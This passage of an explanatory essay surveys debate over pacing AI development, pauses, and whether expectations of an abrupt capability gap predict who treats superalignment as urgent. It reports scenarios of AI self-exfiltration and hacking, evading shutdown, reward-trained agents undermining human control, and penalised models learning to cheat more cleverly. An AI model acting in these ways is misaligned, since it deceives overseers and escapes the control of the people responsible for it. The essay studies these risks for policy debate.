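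Setting a cap is hard partly because overseers can't reliably tell which systems are misaligned, so the cap would have to cover every system they haven't shown to be safe. They also don't know what level of capability is dangerous. If their estimate could be 10 index points too high, they have to set the cap 10 points lower, which at the recent pace means stopping more than eight months earlier. Companies would lose money during those months, and nobody could show them that the margin had been necessary.

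### Whether a pause stores up a jump

A company that stops training can keep inventing better algorithms and buying chips. When training resumes, it can use them all at once. Suppose overseers improve by 10 points during a one-year pause, while ideas and chips accumulate that would normally have produced 14 points of progress:

| Policy | Change in the gap during the year | Jump when training resumes | Total change |
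|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | +4 | none | +4 |
| Training stops, research continues | −10 | +14 | +4 |
| Training stops, research runs at a quarter of its speed | −10 | +3.5 | −6.5 |

If research continues at full speed during the pause, overseers get a safer year, but the gap then opens abruptly, in a single step of 14 points, and ends up as wide as it would have been without the pause. Companies could avoid this jump by agreeing to resume in smaller steps and to check each new model before training the next, but competitors coming out of a pause would be tempted to skip these steps and checks.

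Davidmanheim would begin with a complete stop to training until companies have agreed on rules. In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman argued that limits on finished models let algorithmic progress pile up, so he would rather limit AI research itself. He prefers caps on computing power and, after those, compulsory delays before deployment. He also doubts that anyone will soon find strong evidence that it is safe to resume training.

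### Rivals and stolen models

A company that slows down alone may fall behind. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that there was "zero chance" of a slowdown, because Elon Musk would never agree to one. Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman have since responded favourably to Amodei's first essay, though approving of an essay doesn't commit them to slowing down.

An agreement between competitors may also break antitrust law. Amodei accepts that some kinds of coordination need government support, and by November *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts* (Seul, Kully and Serafino, 2026) was advising companies on how to reduce their legal risk. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) questions whether the industry should police itself at all, and points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed slowing it. A slowdown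 that kept every company in its current position would benefit the leader. Amodei says that nobody should trust self-regulation as a complete solution.

Theft could undo a slowdown even if every American company took part. Robert Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks it's entirely possible that the Chinese government is already stealing model weights, the files that contain a trained model. Weights alone would give a thief today's abilities, but a thief who also took a year's worth of unused algorithms could train a stronger model while the company was still waiting. Wiblin suggests that Congress require companies to fix their security before they train more powerful models.

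Amodei would combine slower progress at home with export controls on chips, to protect the American lead. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, says Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, has opposed Amodei all year on China and open-source AI. More chips in China would shrink the lead that lets the United States slow down, and a pause cannot withdraw a model that anyone can download.

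President Trump opposes both pacing and binding regulation, and on 29 September he vowed never to "stifle" AI. On the same day he signed a voluntary safety accord with six technology companies. Democrats won November's elections and will have 56 seats in the Senate and at least 250 in the House. To override a veto, they would need 11 more votes in the Senate and up to 40 more in the House. Wiblin reports that four in five Americans want safety rules even if they slow AI down, but he expects an override to be hard.

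### The cost of slowing down

Slowing AI also delays whatever good it would do. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease for which a cure arrived a few years later, and he expects AI to help cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If slowing down delayed those cures by a year, people would die who might have lived. This is one of his reasons for rejecting a full pause, along with the danger that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first and his belief that careful developers can make it safe. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that they couldn't.

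Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei does not explain why he believes this, or how Anthropic would find out if it was wrong. He wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be good if every relevant country and company joined it. If Amodei said yes, his objection to a pause would be that rivals might not join, and a treaty that inspectors could verify might remove it. If he said no, he would have to argue that the benefits of continuing outweigh the risks even without a race.

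Häggström compares AI development to driving in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon, where the driver has to stop rather than just slow down. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a bill that would permanently ban superintelligent AI. With a ban, regulators wouldn't have to choose a safe speed, but they would still have to recognise an AI too powerful to control before somebody finished building it.

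## How views on the gap predict who treats superalignment as urgent

People may disagree about how urgent superalignment is because they have different expectations of how quickly AI systems will outgrow their overseers. Those who expect an abrupt change want the problem solved in advance, while those who expect a gradual one trust developers to find and fix faults as they appear. This explanation fits several prominent people in the debate, but it doesn't predict the combinations of views that others hold.

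### Why an abrupt gap would make the work urgent

An abrupt gap leaves fewer chances to learn from failure. Suppose developers have a 30% chance of finding a safety method that works in each correction cycle. Ten independent cycles before AI becomes dangerous would give them a 97% chance of finding one, compared with 30% for a single cycle. Now suppose early research raises the chance per cycle to 50%. That research would add 20 percentage points to their chance of success if they get one cycle, but less than three if they get ten.

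In Situational Awareness, Leopold Aschenbrenner expects today's methods to mostly work on roughly human-level systems. But if AI then becomes vastly superhuman in under a year, failures could go from a chatbot saying a bad word to a system that has copied itself out of the company's computers and is hacking the military. The first failure anyone notices might already be a catastrophe. If progress stays iterative and developers insist on rigorous testing, he writes, "it should all be doable."

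Aschenbrenner finds an abrupt gap frightening, but he believes superalignment is solvable and opposes a pause. He thinks war, new weapons and authoritarian rule are probably bigger dangers than misaligned AI. He wants companies to be ready to devote a large share of their computing power to automated alignment research. He also wants precautions in case that research fails, such as keeping the strongest models off the internet and leaving biology and chemistry out of their training data.

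Two researchers at leading companies linked the urgency of superalignment to the speed of AI progress in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon left Anthropic with a warning about self-improving AI. Singh's *What is superalignment and why are AI researchers raising concerns?* quotes Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, who put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Hubinger wrote that the company has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and is "not clearly on track" to have one. He specifically feared superintelligence that arises from recursive self-improvement.

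Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had written a few days earlier that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly "at maximum speed for much longer". He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until companies had shared safety standards. His statement implies that today's methods might be good enough for longer if companies moved more slowly.

### Why others trust gradual correction

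In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet. They expect it to transform society over decades, because organisations take a long time to change how they work, and longer still where mistakes are dangerous. A system would have to work reliably on less important tasks before anyone gave it power over important ones, so people would discover serious faults during that earlier use. They call catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative risk they discuss, and would rather make society resilient to many kinds of AI failure.

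In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote to a machine-learning conference in July 2026, Narayanan (2026) called this framework correct and useful "unless/until there's a discontinuity". He also explained why he wasn't very worried about recursive self-improvement. His condition supports the proposed link, since he says a jump would make his approach unsuitable. But smooth growth can also be too fast for overseers to correct, as in the earlier model of AI research when r is 1.5.

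Yann LeCun thinks the danger is too distant to be urgent. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, he wrote that people urgently needed to work out how to control AI much smarter than themselves. LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, replied that people first needed at least a hint of a design for a system smarter than a house cat. He compared Leike's call to someone in 1925 demanding safety rules for jet airliners.

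AI has since become far better at mathematics and programming. This doesn't directly address LeCun's argument that language models lack a cat's understanding of the physical world, but it weakens his conclusion, because an AI system may not need that understanding to speed up AI research.

Economists have a different reason to doubt a sudden acceleration. The Noahpinion post *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* describes work by Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who find that each unit of AI progress requires more research spending than the last. They conclude that ideas are probably getting harder to find, which makes an explosion less likely. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel replies that AI research resembles mathematics, where AI quickly went from nearly useless to producing major results. Noah Smith, who writes the blog, doubts that people concerned about AI safety should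 be arguing about an intelligence explosion at all.

Gradual progress might also make it easier for governments to correct course. According to *toby ord on where agi timelines go wrong*, a summary of Ord's views, today's warnings rest on predictions, but if progress is gradual, the abilities of real systems will eventually make the danger visible. Ord thinks this makes an agreement between the United States and China not to build superintelligence more plausible than people assume. Someone who shares that hope can find gradual progress reassuring even if they doubt that companies will correct themselves.

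### Whether Christiano changed his mind about continuity

Paul Christiano made the best-known case for gradual takeoff in 2018. On 9 November 2026, he opened the first of three Hinton Lectures in Toronto by saying he sees a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, by which he means that AI systems pursue their own goals and nobody, including the US president, can stop them. He sees meaningful risk even within 6 to 12 months. He would put the chance of a takeover at about even if people built AI as quickly and easily as they could.

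Paul Christiano's estimates have risen quickly. In a 2023 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he gave extremely powerful AI a 15% chance of arriving by 2030 and 40% by 2040. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, from September 2026, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over three. Two months later, in *Paul Christiano*, he told Patel (2026) that the one-year risk was closer to 10% than to 1%, and gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers don't slow down. He says these numbers are subjective beliefs and don't come from a model.

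Several recent results alarmed an OpenAI board member, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026). He cited a test of freelance jobs that take people about ten hours. AI systems completed fewer than 2% of them acceptably a year ago and now complete about 40%. He also said that AI made more progress in mathematics in October than in the previous decade. In two months, he raised his estimate of the chance that AI progress would keep accelerating from 50% to about two-thirds, though he has little confidence in the data.

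Christiano told Patel that the most obvious error in his past predictions was that AI moved much faster than he expected. He fears the feedback loop in AI research, which doesn't require any single breakthrough. In his September statement, Christiano wrote that within six months of full automation, AI algorithms could improve more than they have since 2017, when the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, appeared. That would be nine years of progress in six months, or about 18 times the usual pace. An overseer who takes six months to make corrections would face all of that progress within a single cycle.

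He also still expects smaller failures to come before larger ones. BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”* reports that he described the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents as very small-scale harms that could become irreversible with much more powerful systems. In the lectures, he says the past few months have brought roughly what he would expect shortly before something really bad happened.

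The mathematics results are the best evidence that he now takes jumps more seriously. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports that in his second lecture he asked what would happen if machine learning advanced in the same way. He noted that machine learning is messier than mathematics and more limited by computing power, though it also attracts more investment. Still, he has changed his view of speed much more clearly than his view of continuity. In 2018 he had already given a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, so his warning doesn't contradict the essay.

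Christiano is therefore a counterexample only if "abrupt" means a jump. If it also includes smooth growth too fast to correct, he fits the claim, because he now takes an abrupt gap more seriously than he did and is more alarmed. A change in one person's views is also better evidence for the link than a comparison of two people who differ in many other ways.

The link still doesn't explain most of his career, since he spent years working on alignment while expecting gradual progress. His shorter forecasts seem to have changed how strongly he wants developers to slow down. He now wants companies to pause algorithmic progress until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. He doesn't expect existing research to be enough. According to Patel, he thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control. He puts the chance that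 his own organisation, the Alignment Research Center, will succeed closer to 10% than 50%.

### People who fit the claim badly

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think the danger is extreme whether AI improves quickly or slowly, because safety methods developed before AI can take over must work on the first try once it can. But they want governments to stop the development of superintelligence by international agreement rather than have the world rely on superalignment research. Doom Debates' *Eliezer Yudkowsky Post-Debate Reaction, Elon's New Frenemy* (2026) lists a post by Yudkowsky called *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*.

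They are among the people in the debate most alarmed that nobody has solved superalignment, but also among those least convinced that a research programme will solve it in time. Whether they treat it as urgent depends on which of these views "urgent" refers to.

Leike, who now works at Anthropic, treats superalignment as more urgent than his trust in iteration would suggest. In a 2022 essay, he wrote that he was optimistic about OpenAI's alignment approach partly because researchers could learn from each round of experiments. Yet he later led the company's superalignment team and resigned partly because it lacked computing power.

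Research lead times explain some of these cases, since slow research can be urgent even when the gap opens gradually.

Two forecasters who disagreed about the likelihood of an intelligence explosion still reached similar conclusions about what to do. In November 2026, Patel brought together Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil for *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). Kokotajlo saw a more than 50% chance of an explosion before 2029 that would produce AI better than any human expert. Erdil put the chance at about 20%, and his median date for full automation is 2040. They agreed that society needs a realistic plan either way, and that the United States should stop antagonising China if superintelligence will require a global treaty.

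People with very different forecasts may still have the same priorities. Suppose preparation costs 1 unit and would prevent 10 units of damage if an intelligence explosion happened. At a 50% chance, the expected benefit is 5, and at 20% it is 2, so both forecasters should prepare. Someone who put the chance at 5% would expect a benefit of only 0.5 and should spend the money elsewhere. In this example, we can predict whether someone will prepare from whether their forecast is above or below 10%.

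### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

People who agree the problem is urgent still have to decide who should be in charge as the gap opens. Christiano discussed this in a 2018 interview with 80,000 Hours. Suppose an AI system proposes a particle accelerator design and defends it with a physics argument that nobody can follow. People can approve the design and see what happens, or they can refuse every proposal they don't understand and permanently give up whatever those proposals would have achieved.

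This problem arises even if the gap opens slowly. A pensions ministry that approved only plans its staff understood would reject more of the AI's proposals every year, including some good ones. If it also approved plans they didn't understand, staff would be signing decisions they could no longer judge. If the gap opened abruptly, the ministry would face the same choice with less time to think.

Critics use "handoverism" for the view that people should eventually let AI take charge. Few leading figures accept the label. Leike has denied that he supports a handover, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called turning government over to AI a terrible idea. Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reports that Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI strongly oppose even a gradual handover. Altman added that preventing one would require dealing with competitive pressure and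 with accidental and deliberate transfers of control.

Some people who worry less about self-improvement also want humans to stay in charge. Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI but was writing for himself, says in Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* that fear of recursive self-improvement has become unfocused and extreme. He distinguishes weak recursion, in which a technology helps produce more of itself, from stronger kinds, and notes that researchers have long used AI to improve AI. But he wants laws to stop companies from letting AI control the development of its successors with little human oversight. Opposition to giving AI that control is so widespread that it is a poor guide to how fast someone expects the gap to open.

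Opposing a handover of control to AI is also easier than preventing one. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *AI #197* that once superintelligence exists, strong forces will push people to give it control, and every known alternative looks worse in some way. He concludes that companies shouldn't build it without a good plan. The question of how to prevent a handover is urgent for Kokotajlo, who expects superintelligence in 2027, but someone who expects AI to stay near human level for decades can put it off.

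### What surveys show about the link

For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger from AI. The concerned group, all experts in relevant fields, gave a median 20% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The sceptical group, mostly forecasters with strong records, gave 0.12%. They spent weeks discussing their reasons and looking for questions whose answers, due by 2030, would bring their forecasts closer together.

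To value such a question, researchers need to know how likely each answer is and what each group would believe after learning it. Suppose the groups are 20 points apart, and there is a 25% chance of an answer that would narrow the difference to 16. If the other answer would leave it unchanged, the expected difference is

0.25 × 16 + 0.75 × 20 = 19

Answering the question would then close 5% of the difference on average. The study found about the same figure for one of its best questions, which was whether evaluators would conclude that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down.

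Neither group moved much towards the other, but they disagreed far less about the distant future. The sceptics gave a median 30% chance of severe harm from AI over the next thousand years, and the concerned group gave 40%. Severe harm included extinction, large falls in population and very low wellbeing. The shorter-term and long-term questions covered different harms, so their figures aren't directly comparable, but they still suggest that much of the disagreement was about when AI would become dangerous. The study chose people because they disagreed, so its results may not apply to AI researchers in general.

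Severin Field's 2025 survey of 111 AI experts found a different division, between those who saw AI as a controllable tool and those who saw it as an uncontrollable agent. The two groups differed over how much AI safety matters. Of all the experts surveyed, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different aims will tend to seek the same useful things, such as resources and their own survival. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such ideas. Unfamiliarity may make people less concerned, but people who dismiss the danger also have less reason to read about it.

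AI Impacts has asked AI researchers about an intelligence explosion directly. In its 2022 survey, 54% thought the argument for one had at least about an even chance of being broadly correct. Separately, 69% wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority. These totals don't show whether the same people gave both answers:

| If the link is | Share who want more safety research among those who find the explosion argument plausible | Share among everyone else |
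|---|---|---|
| As strong as the totals allow | 100% | 33% |
| Absent | 69% | 69% |
| Reversed as far as the totals allow | 43% | 100% |

Even if belief in the argument were linked as strongly as possible to support for more safety research, a third of the people who found the argument unlikely would still want more of that research. The question also covered AI safety in general, which is much broader than superalignment.

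The claim that views on the gap largely predict who finds superalignment urgent is still an impression, drawn mostly from well-known people. One could test it directly by asking the same researchers how much they expect AI to improve in one correction cycle, how soon they expect it to surpass them, and how they would divide a safety budget. The claim would have real support if, among researchers with similar timelines, answers about the correction cycle still predicted how they would divide the budget.

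### Other beliefs that affect urgency

Timelines are the most obvious rival explanation for who treats superalignment as urgent, because they tend to go together with views on the gap. Kokotajlo expects AI to improve very fast and to surpass people soon, while LeCun expects neither, so comparing them can't show which belief matters more. It would help to look at people who hold only one of the two beliefs, such as someone who expects slow progress until an abrupt gap in 2060, or someone who expects AI to pass human level next year and then improve slowly.

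People also disagree about how likely AI is to have harmful aims, how well safety methods will carry over to stronger systems, and whether superhuman ability brings power. Suppose someone estimates the risk over the next decade by multiplying four chances, each of which assumes that the previous conditions hold: that AI far surpasses people, that it has harmful aims, that nobody corrects it in time, and that it is able to take control. With chances of 50%, 50%, 80% and 80%, the risk is 16%. Changing one belief at a time gives:

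| Belief that changes | New chance | Risk over the decade |
|---|---|---|
| AI far surpasses people this decade | 5% | 1.6% |
| AI has harmful aims | 5% | 1.6% |
| Nobody corrects it in time | 20% | 4% |
| AI is able to take control | 10% | 2% |

With these invented numbers, two people can agree about the gap and still reach very different conclusions. Expecting a gradual gap mainly changes someone's estimate of the chance that nobody corrects the system in time. Here that cuts the estimated risk to a quarter, while the other changes cut it to an eighth or a tenth.

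Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree about harmful aims as well as speed. A main point of their discussion was how future AI systems that greatly outnumber and outthink people would treat people, and whether it is useful evidence that today's systems mostly seem nice. Aschenbrenner takes some comfort from how often deep learning does what its developers intended. Christiano is less reassured because developers train AI agents to maximize reward, and recent incidents suggest that this can lead the agents to undermine human control.

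Whether fixes carry over from one step to the next matters most to people who expect many small steps. In his introduction to the lectures, Robert Wiblin reports Christiano's view that models penalised for cheating sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. If that keeps happening, extra rounds of correction help much less than in the example with ten independent tries.

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that superhuman ability brings power. They think people are already close to the limit of what is possible at some important tasks, and predicted that AI would not be much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. Hackenburg and colleagues have since found AI systems more persuasive than elite debaters on policy questions and better than professionals at raising money for charity. These results count against the prediction but don't refute it, since people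 may give to charity willingly. Christiano, by contrast, argues in his second lecture that AI could overpower people through hacking, politics, robots and new weapons.

People's jobs may also affect what they call urgent. Infobae cites Gizmodo's observation that some safety organisations raise money and benefit from a sense of urgency, though Gizmodo considered it cynical to treat that as the whole explanation. AI companies have the opposite incentive, since they generally earn more by releasing stronger models, so the warnings from Hubinger and Pachocki are harder to dismiss as self-interest.

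The positions of the main people in the debate compare as follows:

| Person | View of the gap | Main reason | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | Could open abruptly, in under a year | AI will automate AI research | A much larger alignment effort and strong security, without a pause |
| Pachocki | Full-speed progress will soon outrun safeguards | No lab has solved alignment and monitoring | Voluntary slowdowns and international coordination |
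| Christiano | Could open abruptly through fast growth | Feedback in AI research, and training that rewards high scores | Pause algorithmic progress until security improves |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Speed matters little | Safety methods must work the first time | Stop development by international agreement |
| Leike | Manageable if each step is small | Each aligned model can help align the next | Automate alignment research |
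| Erdil | About a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 | Expects full automation around 2040 | A realistic plan, made now |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Gradual unless there is a discontinuity | Institutions adopt technology slowly | Resilience to many kinds of failure |
| LeCun | Distant and gradual | Language models lack basic understanding of the world | Better AI designs first |
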